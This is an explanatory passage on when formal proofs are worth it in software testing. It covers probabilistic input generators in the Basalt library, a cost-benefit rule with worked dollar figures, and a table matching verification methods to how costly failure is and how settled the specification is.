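Proof can also improve the tests themselves. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026), in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing*, built a library called Basalt in which a developer can prove how often an input generator produces each kind of input. One of their examples generates a whole number by stopping at 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise adding 1 and repeating. The chance of getting exactly n is

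> 1/2ⁿ⁺¹

This generator can produce every whole number, so it would pass an ordinary completeness check. But the chance of a number above 30 is 1/2³¹, or about one in two billion, so a test would almost certainly miss a fault that affects only those numbers. With Basalt, the developer can prove a minimum probability for the inputs that matter. Ng and colleagues used it to prove such properties for tests of Cedar, a language for access rules.

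### When is a proof worth it?

The choice depends mainly on what a failure would cost and how often the specification changes. As a rough rule, a proof is worth having if

> (chance that tests miss a fault that a proof would catch) × (cost of the failure) > (cost of one proof) × (number of times someone has to redo it)

Suppose the chance of such a fault is 1 in 100, and a proof costs $5 in computing plus $100 for an hour of an expert's time. If a failure would cost $2,000, the expected loss is $20, so the proof isn't worth it. If a failure would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000, and the proof is clearly worth it. If a failure would cost $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000. One proof would be a good investment, but a specification that changes every month would require 12 proofs a year, costing $1,260.

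These figures are invented, and the first is hard to estimate in practice. Still, the calculation shows why cheaper computing alone doesn't decide the question. Most of the cost in this example is the time an expert needs to check that the specification and the model are right.

| | Specification still changing | Specification settled |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure is cheap** | A few example tests and the most obvious properties. Example: a trial version of a shop's website | Property-based tests on every change. Example: a function that formats sales reports |
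| **Failure is costly** | Property-based tests with many inputs, and contracts that stay on in use. Example: the rules for refunds | A proof, tests of the finished program, and contracts where it meets other software. Example: a library that reads files from strangers |

Exhaustive checking can replace the proof whenever the possible inputs are few enough to try.

The most awkward case is when a failure would be serious and the specification keeps changing, but usually only part of the specification changes. A shop may revise its refund rules every month, while its rule that no order is ever charged twice will probably stay the same for years. The AI system can prove that rule once and keep the proof as long as the code for charging customers doesn't change. Property-based tests and contracts can cover the rest.
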